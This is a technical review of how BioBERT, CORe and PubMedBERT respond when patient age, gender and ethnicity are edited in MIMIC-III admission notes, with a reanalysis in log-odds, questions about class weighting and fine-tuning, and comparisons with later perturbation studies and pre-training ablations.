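BioBERT, CORe and PubMedBERT rank the MIMIC-III admission notes about equally well, but they may rely on different information in them. Van Aken and colleagues investigated this in 2022 by changing a few words about the patient in every test note and measuring how much each model's predictions changed.

### The edits and the averages

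The researchers first collected the phrases that doctors used for a patient's age, gender and ethnicity in the training notes. A program then made several versions of each of the 9,829 test notes, each with one characteristic set to one value and the rest of the note kept the same. If the note already had that value, the program left it unchanged, and if the note didn't mention the characteristic, the program added it.

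The gender test uses female, male and transgender versions, and the program changes the pronouns as well as the description of the patient. The ethnicity test uses five versions: White, African American, Hispanic, Asian and no mention. The age test uses 73, one for each year from 18 to 89 and one with the tag that MIMIC-III uses for patients over 90, so it takes about 717,000 predictions per model and task.

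Van Aken and colleagues averaged each model's predictions over all the notes in a version. For each version, this gives one average for death and one for each diagnosis code. Their charts for gender and ethnicity show the 24 most common codes. Every version contains the same patients, so a difference between two averages can only come from the edited words. The method also works for very rare groups, such as transgender patients, who appear in only seven training notes.

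For the diagnosis charts, the researchers converted the averages into deviations:

c_i = p_i − (1/N) · Σ p_j, summed over all versions j other than i.

Here p_i is the average predicted probability of a diagnosis in version i, and N is the number of other versions. For example, CORe's average predicted probability of death is 0.239 for the female version, 0.245 for the male and 0.229 for the transgender one. The transgender deviation is 0.229 − (0.239 + 0.245)/2 = −0.013. The female deviation is 0.239 − (0.245 + 0.229)/2 = +0.002, which is positive even though the female average is lower than the male one. An unusual value for one version therefore shifts the deviations of all the others, so "female" and "male" may both look raised on a chart only because the value for "transgender" is low.

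The test's size is an improvement on 2021, when van Aken and colleagues switched gender in just 20 notes and found that CORe's predicted mortality was 5% higher on average for men. Across all 9,829 notes, CORe's average prediction is 0.006 higher for men than for women, a relative difference of 2.5%.

An average can hide effects on individual patients, because it doesn't change if an edit raises the predicted risk for half of them and lowers it equally for the other half. The edits are also made without regard to the patient's illness, so a woman with ovarian cancer becomes a man with ovarian cancer, and an 80-year-old with decades of heart disease becomes an 18-year-old with the same history. Some of the measured response may be due to these unrealistic notes.

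### Effects on predicted mortality

The averages for gender and ethnicity differ little between versions, but a great deal between models:

| Version of the notes | BioBERT | CORe | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.119 | 0.239 | 0.335 |
| Male | 0.121 | 0.245 | 0.333 |
| Transgender | 0.117 | 0.229 | 0.326 |
| No ethnicity mentioned | 0.120 | 0.243 | 0.333 |
| White | 0.119 | 0.235 | 0.329 |
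| African American | 0.116 | 0.239 | 0.329 |
| Hispanic | 0.118 | 0.237 | 0.331 |
| Asian | 0.118 | 0.238 | 0.330 |

All three models predict the lowest risk for the transgender version. Van Aken and colleagues suggest this is because the few transgender patients in the training data were fairly young, and they warn that the low predictions could harm older transgender patients. PubMedBERT gives women a slightly higher risk than men, and the other two models do the opposite.

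Mentioning any ethnicity lowers the predicted risk in every model, but the order of the four groups varies between models. Of the four, CORe gives the lowest risk to White patients and the highest to African American patients, while BioBERT does the reverse. These gaps are only 0.003 to 0.004, too small to support firm conclusions about the order.

The models differ far more clearly in their response to age than to gender or ethnicity. BioBERT's average predicted risk hardly changes between ages 18 and 89 and rises only with the tag for patients over 90. CORe's average predicted risk follows the death rate by age in the training data, including accidental peaks and troughs. PubMedBERT predicts a higher risk than the others at most ages, with a small rise after 60 and a steeper one after 90.

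### Effects on predicted diagnoses

Van Aken and colleagues plotted predictions for eight diagnoses against patient age and found similar curves for all three models, with small differences on conditions such as irregular heartbeat. In each model, acute kidney failure becomes more likely with age and drug abuse less likely. Oddly, all three predict irregular heartbeat more often at 73 than at 74. The researchers take this as a sign that BERT models treat each age as a separate word and don't capture that the numbers are consecutive.

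Gender and ethnicity have more varied effects, and PubMedBERT's predictions change the most. The word "transgender" lowers its probabilities for most of the common diagnoses, with exceptions such as irregular heartbeat and drug abuse. The model predicts hypertension and drug abuse more often for African American patients and unspecified anaemia more often for Hispanic patients. It predicts chronic kidney disease more often when the note doesn't mention ethnicity.

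CORe and BioBERT respond less strongly, but in both, describing the patient as "African American" lowers the predicted probability of many diagnoses, more so in CORe. A hospital that relied on such a model might order fewer tests for these patients. BioBERT's largest response to gender is a drop in urinary tract disorders for men, which makes anatomical sense.

### The case for pre-training as the cause

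Van Aken and colleagues attribute these differences to pre-training because, by their account, everything else was equal. The models had the same architecture and were fine-tuned on the same labelled notes, with a batch size of 20, a learning rate of 0.00005, dropout of 0.1 and 1,000 warm-up steps.

The comparison between BioBERT and CORe is the most persuasive. CORe started from BioBERT's weights and kept its vocabulary, so differences in starting weights or vocabulary can't explain the result, as they might in a comparison with PubMedBERT. CORe's extra training, on matching admission text to outcome text, could have taught it that old patients die more often. After fine-tuning, CORe's predictions follow the hospital's death rate by age and BioBERT's do not, which fits that explanation.

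BioBERT's results weaken this argument. The researchers fine-tuned it separately for each task. The version fine-tuned to predict diagnoses responds to age about as much as the other models do, while the version fine-tuned to predict mortality ignores age below 90. Both started from the same checkpoint, so PubMed pre-training cannot have left BioBERT unable to use a patient's age. Whether it uses age also depends on fine-tuning. The mortality task has one yes-or-no label per note, compared with about 11 diagnosis codes, so helpful pre-training may matter more for mortality. But chance may also matter more when the labels contain less information, and the study reports no repeated runs with different seeds.

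### Average risk and class balancing

BioBERT's average prediction of 0.12 is close to the actual death rate of 10.5%, but CORe's is about 0.24 and PubMedBERT's is about 0.33, more than three times the actual rate. The averages are the same for the versions that don't mention ethnicity, which are nearly identical to the original notes, so the edits didn't cause the overestimates.

Ordinary fine-tuning should not produce averages this high. A standard classifier includes a constant term that raises or lowers all predictions together. When training has minimised the usual loss, that term makes the average prediction on the training set equal to the actual death rate. Early stopping can leave a gap between the two, but an average of 0.33 suggests another cause.

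Class balancing is a likely candidate. Survivors greatly outnumber deaths, by about 8.5 to 1 in the admission notes, so developers often give each death more weight in the loss to increase the rare class's influence on training. In their 2021 paper, van Aken and colleagues list class balancing, on or off, among the settings in their random search. The 2022 paper does not mention class balancing.

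Suppose a group of similar patients has a true death rate of p, and each death counts w times. The model does best by predicting the q that minimises

−[ w · p · log q + (1 − p) · log(1 − q) ].

The solution is q = w·p / (w·p + 1 − p). Equivalently, q/(1 − q) = w · p/(1 − p), so weighting multiplies everyone's predicted odds of death by w. With w = 8.5 and a true risk of 0.05, the prediction becomes 0.425 / (0.425 + 0.95) = 0.31.

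Weighting also magnifies small differences between patients, by a factor equal to the slope of q with respect to p, w / (w·p + 1 − p)². At a risk of 0.05, this factor is 8.5 / 1.375², or about 4.5.

| True risk | Prediction with deaths weighted 8.5 times | Magnification of small differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 4.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.4 |

Weighting deaths more heavily in training magnifies changes in predicted risk, especially for low-risk patients, who are the majority. If two models had learned the same risk for every patient and the same response to the word "woman", but only one had been trained with this weighting, the word would move that model's prediction several times as far for a typical patient. AUROC would not reveal the difference, because both models would rank the patients in the same order.

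The same weighting can produce quite different average risks. It would raise the average from 0.105 to 0.50 in a model that gave every patient the same risk, but leave it at 0.105 in a model that perfectly separated patients who died from those who survived. CORe and PubMedBERT could therefore have been trained with the same weighting, and BioBERT with none. This is an inference from the averages, and nothing in the published record confirms it. Van Aken and colleagues note in the caption to their age chart that the three models are "differently calibrated", but they still compare the raw probabilities.

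### The same results in log-odds

The comparison is fairer in log-odds, which are log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. Weighting multiplies the odds by a constant, so it adds the same number to everyone's log-odds and doesn't change the differences between versions. The table below converts the published averages to log-odds and gives the gap between the highest and lowest versions.

| Largest gap between versions | BioBERT | CORe | PubMedBERT |
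|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, in probability | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| Gender, in log-odds | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Ethnicity, in probability | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Ethnicity, in log-odds | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Changing a patient's gender shifts PubMedBERT's predictions about twice as much as BioBERT's when measured in probability, but by the same amount when measured in log-odds. CORe responds most to gender on both measures, shifting four times as much as BioBERT in probability and a little over twice as much in log-odds. For ethnicity, PubMedBERT becomes the least sensitive of the three models when log-odds are used. Only the diagnosis results therefore support its reputation for sensitivity.

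All of these effects are small. A change of 0.09 in log-odds would raise a patient's risk of death from 10% to about 10.8%.

The conversion is only approximate because the paper reports average probabilities, and an exact figure would require individual predictions. The log-odds of an average probability differ from the average of the patients' log-odds, so the calculation understates the response of a model whose predictions are widely spread. For example, if a model gives three quarters of its patients a risk of 0.05 and the rest a risk of 0.81, the average is 0.24 and the calculation gives only about two fifths of the true shift. The spread of predictions could differ between BioBERT and the other two models, CORe and PubMedBERT. Rounding adds an error of up to 0.01 to BioBERT's gender figure.

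BioBERT's lack of response to age is harder to explain by its lower average prediction. An age effect of 0.5 in log-odds would raise a patient's predicted risk from 0.12 to 0.18 in an unweighted model and from 0.24 to 0.34 in one with CORe's average, so a lower average makes the age curve flatter but not flat. Of all the mortality results, the contrast between BioBERT and CORe on age is most likely to reflect a real difference in what the models learned.

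The diagnosis charts may have the same problem of scale, since they also show differences in probability, and van Aken and colleagues don't give each model's average for each code. If PubMedBERT's diagnosis probabilities were higher overall, its deviations would look larger. However, scale alone does not easily explain differences in direction. "African American" raises the probability of hypertension in PubMedBERT but lowers the probability of most diagnoses in CORe, so the models probably respond to the words differently.

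### Inconsistencies in the fine-tuning record

The claim that the models differ only in pre-training assumes identical fine-tuning, but the published scores cast doubt on that. The 2022 paper gives CORe a diagnosis score of 83.54, which is its 2021 score with ICD+, the variant that adds finer codes and description words to the labels. It gives BioBERT 82.81, which is its 2021 score without ICD+. A consistent comparison would have used 83.39 for CORe and 82.81 for BioBERT without ICD+, or 83.54 and 83.17 with it. PubMedBERT was probably fine-tuned without ICD+, because Grundmann and colleagues later came within 0.2 points of its score when they left ICD+ out and fell well short when they used it.

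The published CORe checkpoint fits this reading. The Berlin group distributes its models under the name DATEXIS, and its description of the diagnosis model, *CORe Model*, lists 9,237 output labels, including four-digit codes and words. Ordinary fine-tuning would have produced 1,266 labels. Van Aken posted the model file on 30 November 2021, according to the upload history of DATEXIS's *CORe-clinical-diagnosis-prediction* (2021). An earlier workshop version of the behavioural study appeared that same month.

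If the researchers tested this checkpoint, CORe and BioBERT were trained on different labels. Because ICD+ links codes during training, this difference could easily change how a mention of ethnicity affects a whole group of related codes. It would complicate the finding that "African American" lowers diagnoses more in CORe than in BioBERT, but it would not affect the mortality results, because ICD+ applies only to coded outcomes.

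The two versions of the study also describe the fine-tuning differently. In the workshop version, van Aken and colleagues write that they reused the fine-tuned models from their 2021 paper and newly fine-tuned only PubMedBERT. In the published version, they write that they fine-tuned all three models from public checkpoints with the same settings. The AUROCs and mortality tables are identical in both versions. New training runs would almost certainly have changed some of those numbers, so the workshop description is probably the accurate one.

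A random search chose the settings of the 2021 models, including whether to use class balancing, and the researchers never published the values selected for each model. BioBERT could have ended up with balancing off and CORe with balancing on. In that case, the single list of settings in the 2022 paper may describe only PubMedBERT.

The study's code does not settle these questions. In *Behavioral Testing of Clinical NLP Models*, van Aken's guide to the repository covers only the testing program, which takes an already fine-tuned model as input. The example command runs the published CORe diagnosis checkpoint, which is further weak support for the ICD+ reading. For the mortality model, a second DATEXIS description, also titled *CORe Model*, explains how to calculate a risk from the model's two outputs but does not mention class weights. Anyone with access to MIMIC-III could run that model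 on the original test notes and compare its average predicted risk with 10.5%, but only the training settings would show for certain whether the researchers had weighted the deaths.

### Comparison with harmless edits

A model may also react to an edit for reasons unrelated to the patient. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead kept the original gender and reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed its answer to 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions, well within chance.

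Yang and colleagues argue that nobody can edit gender alone, because any edit also changes the wording, and the model may respond to that. They recommend rewording each text by about as many words as the gender edit changes, then testing whether the gender edit has a larger effect.

*The MedPerturb Dataset (2025)* contains 800 clinical texts in which a language model swapped or removed the patient's gender or altered the writing style. It leaves out conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, which avoids the impossible patients of the 2022 study. The paper reported that such edits influence language models more than they influence human experts. But when a stricter method compared the effects of these edits with those of harmless rewording, only 5 of 120 statistical tests remained significant. The method can still detect bias, since it found a clear gender effect when models guessed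 people's occupations from short biographies.

The 2022 study has no such baseline, but this matters less than it would for a count of changed answers. If rewording raises some predictions and lowers others, the effects will largely cancel out over 9,829 notes. A fine-tuned BERT model also gives the same output for the same input, whereas large language models often add randomness when they generate an answer.

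The ethnicity results may reflect a consistent reaction to wording, which would not cancel out. Doctors mention ethnicity only occasionally, so this edit usually adds words to a note. Specifying any of the four ethnicities lowers the predicted risk of death in all three models. The models may associate any mention of ethnicity with lower risk, or they may react to the unusual phrase in the opening line. Inserting an irrelevant word such as "left-handed" would help distinguish these explanations. Without that control, the differences among the four ethnicities are better evidence of ethnicity's effect than the drop from "no mention", because all four versions contain an added phrase.

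The same caution applies to newer studies that add text. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage (2026)* describes a test that appends one phrase to an otherwise fixed emergency case, such as one saying that the patient needs an interpreter or has no insurance. The baseline is the case with nothing appended, so the measured difference combines the effect of the phrase's meaning with the effect of adding any phrase at all.

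### DeVisE and the larger models

*DeVisE* (Tagliabue, Boll and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the 2022 study. It tests eight large language models on admission notes built for 1,001 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV, and on 166,731 altered versions with one change each. About 25,000 versions change age, gender or ethnicity, and the rest change a vital sign, such as heart rate or blood pressure. The models predicted death and length of stay from instructions alone, without fine-tuning on hospital outcomes. Any association between ethnicity and length of stay, for example, must therefore come from their earlier training, which removes one of the main uncertainties about the BERT results.

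Age again had the largest demographic effect, with longer predicted stays for older patients. Changing gender or ethnicity had less effect on average, but for some models and groups it changed the predicted length-of-stay category in up to 23% of cases. Where the effects were significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter stays for women and for White and Asian patients. Predictions from Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-120B changed most with gender and ethnicity, while those from Qwen-2.5 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 were the most stable. Tagliabue and colleagues did not compare these edits with harmless ones, so some predictions may again have changed because of the wording.

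Changes to vital signs have a medically expected direction of effect, which demographic edits lack. If a patient's heart rate moves from normal to dangerously high, for example, the predicted risk of death should rise. Tagliabue and colleagues ran the tests on full notes and on short templates that list only the demographic details and vital signs. Five of the eight models belong to two families, so models that share a starting point can be compared. The table shows the results for predicting death.

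| Model | Starting point | Accuracy, full notes | Changed predictions, full notes | Changed predictions, templates | Shifts in the expected direction, full notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Same model | 71% | 15.0% | 29.5% | 69.5% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B (medical) | Llama-3.3-70B | 82% | 4.0% | 10.4% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B (general) | Llama-3.3-70B | 60% | 1.8% | 25.0% | 72.4% |
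| Phi-4 | Same model | 28% | 0.9% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Meditron3-Phi4 (medical) | Phi-4 | 41% | 0.6% | 26.6% | 69.8% |

A low rate of changed predictions can mean that a model is stable or that it gives nearly everyone the same answer. Only 7% of the patients died, so a model with 28% accuracy must have predicted death for most of the survivors. Phi-4's predictions on full notes change in only 0.9% of cases, perhaps because it predicts death so strongly that a new heart rate rarely reverses the prediction. On templates, where its accuracy is 73%, its predictions change in 32.4% of cases.

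Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the medical models react less to vital signs in full notes because they learned cautious habits from biomedical text. The 2022 study made a similar inference, but the Llama family gives a reason to doubt this explanation. On full notes, OpenBioLLM, which had further training on medical material, does change its predictions less often than Llama. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, whose further training aimed at general step-by-step reasoning, changes them even less often, so medical text is evidently not needed to make a Llama model less responsive. On templates, DeepSeek-R1-Distill changes more of its predictions than OpenBioLLM (25.0% versus 10.4%), so which of the two is more sensitive depends on how much of the note they receive.

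## Experiments that separate the corpus from vocabulary, starting weights and training objective

BioBERT, CORe and PubMedBERT differ in several parts of their pre-training at once, so comparing them can't show which part matters. Other researchers have trained sets of models that differ in fewer respects. Most tested them on text-mining tasks, such as finding disease names in a research abstract or deciding whether a sentence describes a drug interaction. The answers to these tasks are already in the text, whereas outcome prediction concerns what happens to the patient later, so the results are only indirect evidence about predicting diagnoses or deaths. None of these experiments measured how a model responds to age, gender or ethnicity.

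### The PubMedBERT ablations

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to measure how much that part contributes. Gu and colleagues ran several on PubMedBERT, using BLURB, their own benchmark of 13 biomedical datasets covering six kinds of task. The BLURB score averages the results within each kind of task, then averages those six figures. Each result is the mean of five or ten fine-tuning runs.

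The last column below is recalculated from their published scores. It excludes question answering and sentence similarity because these tasks use the three small datasets that Gu and colleagues describe as especially sensitive to the random seed.

| Starting weights | Vocabulary | Masking | BLURB score | Without the small datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | General | Word pieces | 79.16 | 80.17 |
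| BERT | General | Whole words | 79.96 | 80.45 |
| Random | PubMed | Word pieces | 79.62 | 79.65 |
| Trained on Wikipedia and books | PubMed | Probably whole words | 80.03 | 80.83 |
| Random (PubMedBERT) | PubMed | Whole words | 81.16 | 80.74 |
| BERT (BioBERT as released) | General | Word pieces | 80.34 | 80.08 |

Whole-word masking, which changes the training objective but not the corpus, raised the BLURB score by 0.8 points with the general vocabulary and by 1.5 with the PubMed vocabulary. Without the small datasets, the gains fall to 0.3 and 1.1 points.

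The effects of vocabulary and starting weights are harder to separate. With whole-word masking, the model with the PubMed vocabulary beat the one with BERT's vocabulary by 1.2 points on BLURB, but the latter also started from BERT's weights. The fourth model in the table helps separate the two effects because it combines the PubMed vocabulary with earlier training on general text. It scores 0.1 points higher on BLURB than the model with BERT's vocabulary, which would leave 1.1 points for starting from scratch. In the last column, however, the vocabulary gains 0.4 points and starting from scratch loses 0.1.

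Most of that disagreement comes from BioASQ, a dataset with 140 yes-or-no test questions. PubMedBERT scored 87.56 on it and the fourth model scored 79.00. This gap accounts for 0.7 of the 1.1 points that seemed to come from starting from scratch.

PubMedBERT, which was trained from scratch, also had more training on biomedical text than BioBERT. It trained for 62,500 steps with 8,192 sequences per step, a total of 512 million sequences, all from PubMed. *Medical Coding with Biomedical Transformer Ensembles and Zero/Few-shot Learning* (2022) gives BioBERT's batch size as 192, so a million steps on PubMed come to 192 million sequences. When Gu and colleagues halved PubMedBERT's training, its score fell to 80.23, just below BioBERT's. PubMedBERT's lead over BioBERT in text mining may therefore be due as much to the amount of training as to the vocabulary.

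BioBERT also matches the first model in the table on all three listed factors, and both models started from BERT's weights and continued pre-training on PubMed text, but their BLURB scores differ by 1.2 points. This difference is as large as the apparent effect of the vocabulary.

In one ablation that changed only the text, adding full-text articles to the PubMed abstracts lowered the BLURB score slightly, from 81.16 to 81.01. Training the full-text version 60% longer raised it to 81.50. Using a smaller corpus also seems to make little difference to performance. *The Effects of In-domain Corpus Size on pre-training BERT* (2022) reports on models trained on 4, 8 and 12 gigabytes of biomedical text, compared with PubMedBERT's 21. They scored 87.7, 87.9 and 88.0 on finding disease names, against 87.8 for PubMedBERT and 84.3 for BERT.

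Training on a different kind of text has a larger effect than training on more of the same kind. Alsentzer and colleagues built their ClinicalBERT by training BioBERT further on MIMIC-III notes. It scored 77.29 on BLURB, 3.1 points below BioBERT, or 1.7 points below when the small datasets are excluded. The hospital notes evidently made the model worse at tasks based on research abstracts.

### How a vocabulary changes what the model receives

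BERT's tokenizer uses a method called WordPiece. To build a vocabulary, the program starts with single characters and repeatedly joins two existing pieces into a new one, choosing joins that fit the corpus well, until it reaches the planned size. To split a new word, the tokenizer takes the longest entry that matches the beginning of the word, then does the same with what remains. Gu and colleagues list how this works out for some common medical terms:

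| Term | Split under BERT's vocabulary | Pieces, BERT | Pieces, PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| hypertension | hyper-tension | 2 | 1 |
| nephropathy | ne-ph-rop-athy | 4 | 1 |
| lymphoma | l-ym-ph-oma | 4 | 1 |
| clonidine | cl-oni-dine | 3 | 1 |
| lidocaine | lid-oca-ine | 3 | 1 |

A list of these five terms, separated by commas, would take up 20 of BERT's 512 positions but only 9 of PubMedBERT's. The difference is proportionally smaller over a whole note, because much of a note is ordinary words and numbers.

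Suppose a 500-word admission note takes 650 pieces under the PubMed vocabulary, which is typical for MIMIC-IV, and that this is 20% fewer than the 812 or so it would take under BERT's. Both models accept 512 pieces, including two special markers, which leaves 510 for the note. PubMedBERT then receives 78% of the note, or about 390 words, and BioBERT, which uses BERT's vocabulary, receives 63%, or about 315.

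Truncation removes the end of the note, so those 75 extra words would often come from the drug list or the physical examination. Both models receive the opening words, which include the patient's age and gender, but a longer input could change how much a model relies on these details because it provides more evidence about the patient's condition.

Röhr and colleagues partly attribute PubMedBERT's lead on MIMIC-IV to this saving. Their comparison can't test that explanation, because PubMedBERT is also the only one of their five models that started from random weights and the only one trained with whole-word masking.

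The BLURB results offer little support for the idea that a PubMed vocabulary helps by fitting more text into the 512-piece limit. Most of the inputs are far too short for the limit to matter. BioASQ is the exception, with inputs averaging 702 pieces under BERT's vocabulary and 541 under PubMed's. If fitting in more text were decisive, the PubMed vocabulary should help on BioASQ even in a model that started from general text. That model scored 79.00, while BioBERT, which uses BERT's vocabulary, scored 84.14. This is weak evidence against the explanation because the scores come from only 140 questions.

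In *Does the Magic of BERT Apply to Medical Code Assignment?*, Ji, Hölttä and Marttinen (2021) fine-tuned BERT models to assign ICD-9 codes to MIMIC-III discharge summaries. One version received only the first 512 tokens. Another split up to 2,500 tokens into segments, processed each with BERT and combined the results with an additional transformer. On the 50 most common codes, the longer input raised macro-averaged AUROC by five to seven points for BERT, BioBERT, PubMedBERT and ClinicalBERT, so the text after the first 512 tokens clearly matters.

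If PubMedBERT's advantage came from its tokenizer fitting more text into 512 pieces, its lead over BioBERT should shrink with the longer input. Its AUROC lead instead grew from 0.3 to 1.5 points, but its macro-F1 lead fell as predicted, from 2.1 points to a deficit of 2.2. The two measures of the same predictions moved in opposite directions, so this comparison doesn't settle the question either. A cleaner experiment would cut every admission note at the word where BioBERT's input stops, so that both models receive the same text, and check whether PubMedBERT still leads.

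A vocabulary might also help in ways unrelated to length. A model with a single entry for "lidocaine" can learn one vector for the drug, whereas BERT must build its meaning from three fragments that also occur in other words. If so, the best vocabulary for hospital notes would come from hospital notes. *Specialised or Generic?* (2025) found this pattern in models that generate radiology reports, where a tokenizer built from the reports outperformed one built from PubMed. The general tokenizer split words into 2.7 pieces on average.

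The closest evidence on outcome prediction comes from models of coded hospital records. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026) compared eight ways of turning the records into tokens and found that all three design choices behind them affected performance across 74 clinical prediction tasks. Those choices concern how to represent codes and times, not how to split words, so the result makes it plausible that tokenization also affects predictions from admission notes but doesn't show by how much.

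### Adding hospital notes to BERT and BioBERT

Alsentzer and colleagues scored their clinical models on five tasks. In MedNLI, the model decides whether one clinical sentence follows from another. The other four tasks come from i2b2, a US research programme that published annotated hospital notes. In two of these (2010 and 2012), the model finds medical concepts or events, and in the other two (2006 and 2014), it finds names, dates and other identifying details. The scores are accuracy for MedNLI and F1 for the rest.

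| Model | MedNLI | i2b2 2010 | i2b2 2012 | i2b2 2006, identifying details | i2b2 2014, identifying details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.6 | 83.5 | 75.9 | 93.9 | 92.8 |
| BERT + all MIMIC-III notes | 80.8 | 86.4 | 78.5 | 91.5 | 92.6 |
| BioBERT | 80.8 | 86.5 | 78.9 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| BioBERT + all MIMIC-III notes | 82.7 | 87.2 | 78.9 | 94.7 | 92.5 |
| BioBERT + discharge summaries | 82.7 | 87.8 | 78.9 | 94.8 | 92.7 |

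Further training on hospital notes raised BERT's scores by about three points each on MedNLI, i2b2 2010 and i2b2 2012. The PubMed text used to train BioBERT raised them by almost exactly as much, although these tasks concern clinical language. Training BioBERT further on the notes added 1.9 points on MedNLI, 0.7 on i2b2 2010 and nothing on i2b2 2012. Much of the gain from either corpus may therefore come from exposure to medical language in general.

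Training on clinical notes did not help BERT find identifying details, and lowered its score on the 2006 i2b2 task by 2.4 points. Alsentzer and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. The i2b2 tasks contain invented but realistic names and dates, whereas MIMIC-III replaces these details with tags, so the test sentences differ from the text the model was trained on. The result would then be due to the use of tags in MIMIC-III and unrelated to the corpus's medical content.

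The models in the last two rows differ only in the notes they were trained on, and their scores are never more than 0.6 points apart. The two models trained on all notes differ only in their starting weights, and the gap between them reaches 1.9 points on MedNLI and 3.2 on i2b2 2006. In these few controlled comparisons, the starting weights mattered more than the choice of notes. However, both sets of notes come from the same hospital, and the full set includes the discharge summaries.

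Two later studies repeated the comparison between BioBERT and the version with all MIMIC-III notes: *Pretrained Language Models for Biomedical and Clinical Tasks* (Lewis, Ott and colleagues, 2020) and *Clinical ModernBERT* (Lee, Wu and Chiang, 2025). The table gives the change in score from adding the notes.

| Task | Original, 2019 | Lewis, 2020 | Lee, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI | +1.9 | −0.7 | |
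| i2b2 2010 | +0.7 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| i2b2 2012 | 0.0 | +0.4 | −1.9 |
| i2b2 2006, identifying details | −0.1 | | +0.3 |
| i2b2 2014, identifying details | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Alsentzer and colleagues' model, which extended BioBERT with hospital text, originally beat BioBERT on MedNLI but did worse when Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned both models. Lewis and colleagues used BioBERT 1.1, which had a million extra training steps on PubMed. If Alsentzer and colleagues started from an earlier version, part of the reversal may come from comparing their model with a BioBERT that was better trained than their starting point. Either way, an effect this small and unstable is weak evidence that hospital text explains the differences between these models.

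### PubMed, MIMIC and vocabulary in one experiment

Lewis and colleagues also trained new models under more uniform conditions. They used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with much the same architecture but more pre-training, and trained every new model for 500,000 steps on batches of 8,192 sequences. They then fine-tuned each model with five seeds on 18 text-mining tasks, 5 based on clinical text and 13 on research text, and took the median for each task.

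| Pre-training text added | Vocabulary | Starting weights | Clinical tasks | Research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | General | RoBERTa | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| PubMed | General | RoBERTa | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| PubMed | PubMed | Random | 83.4 | 84.4 |
| PubMed and MIMIC-III | General | RoBERTa | 85.0 | 84.0 |
| PubMed and MIMIC-III | PubMed | Random | 85.1 | 84.6 |

The second and fourth rows share their vocabulary, starting weights and number of steps, so the difference between them comes almost entirely from the corpus. Adding MIMIC-III raised the clinical average by 1.5 points and left the research average almost unchanged. The models with a PubMed vocabulary show the same pattern, with a clinical gain of 1.7 points. These comparisons are the best evidence among these experiments that the content of the corpus matters, mainly for tasks that resemble it.

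Changing the vocabulary had less effect. It raised or lowered the clinical average by 0.1 points and raised the research average by 0.3 to 0.6. As in Gu and colleagues' comparison, these figures also include the effect of starting from random weights, because a model with a new vocabulary had to start that way. In a model about three times as large, the two changes together added 1.1 points on clinical tasks.

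MIMIC text helped here but did little for BioBERT, probably in part because these models trained on more of it. MIMIC-III made up about 3.5% of the words in the combined corpus. If Lewis and colleagues sampled in proportion, their models trained on roughly 140 million MIMIC sequences, about 30 times as many as Alsentzer and colleagues used, and each sequence could be four times as long. Mixing the notes with PubMed text may also have kept the models from losing what they learned from articles.

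Röhr and colleagues found no benefit from MIMIC text, but they tested only models trained on it briefly, so longer training might have given a different result.

Some of the clinical gain could come from overlap between the pre-training and test data. Alsentzer and colleagues say that two of their five tasks use MIMIC notes. Lewis and colleagues used four of the same five datasets, so at least one of theirs also contains MIMIC notes.

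### Medical coding

Medical coding is closer to outcome prediction than most text mining tasks are, because it uses the same hospital's notes and the same kind of labels as the diagnosis task. It is easier than outcome prediction in one respect, because the input is the finished discharge summary, in which a doctor has usually written down the diagnoses.

Ji and colleagues compared seven checkpoints on this task, and their ranking depended on the measure. On the 50 most common codes, BlueBERT, which was pre-trained on PubMed and MIMIC-III, had the highest AUROC at 89.4, while PubMedBERT had the highest macro-F1. On all 8,921 codes, PubMedBERT had the highest AUROC at 87.4, but BioBERT had the highest macro-F1 and PubMedBERT the second lowest. BioRedditBERT, a BioBERT trained further on health forum posts, beat ClinicalBERT by 1.8 points in AUROC on the full set. Its macro-F1 was half of ClinicalBERT's,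 however, so the AUROC result probably doesn't show that forum posts prepare a model for discharge summaries better than hospital notes do.

The measured benefit of biomedical text also depended on the fine-tuning design. BioBERT's AUROC on the common codes was 1.7 points higher than BERT's with notes cut at 512 tokens, and 1.9 points higher with the longer input and an ordinary output layer. When Ji and colleagues used an output layer that weights the words of the note separately for each code, the gap grew to 5.1 points, or 6.1 using the other score the paper prints for BERT in this setting. All three designs used the same pre-trained checkpoints. BioBERT's score rose with the new layer, but most of the increase in the gap came from a drop in BERT's score.

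Ji and colleagues' comparison of smaller and larger corpora is relevant because it is unclear which PubMedBERT the Berlin group used. With the longer input, the abstracts-only version had an AUROC of 90.1 on the common codes, and the version with full text had 88.6. With the shorter input, the gap was only 0.3. Ji and colleagues conclude that more pre-training text usually helps, but their AUROCs did not improve consistently. With the longer input, the larger corpus lowered the score for PubMedBERT and BioBERT and raised it for ClinicalBERT. They report single scores, so chance may explain some of these reversals. A simple convolutional network, an older design with no BERT pre-training, reached 90.8.

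### Encoders based on ModernBERT

Since 2025, developers have moved to ModernBERT, a redesign of BERT released in December 2024. It accepts up to 8,192 tokens, has a vocabulary of 50,368 entries and was trained on two trillion tokens of general text and code. Most admission notes fit within the input limit, so medical models built on ModernBERT largely avoid truncating them.

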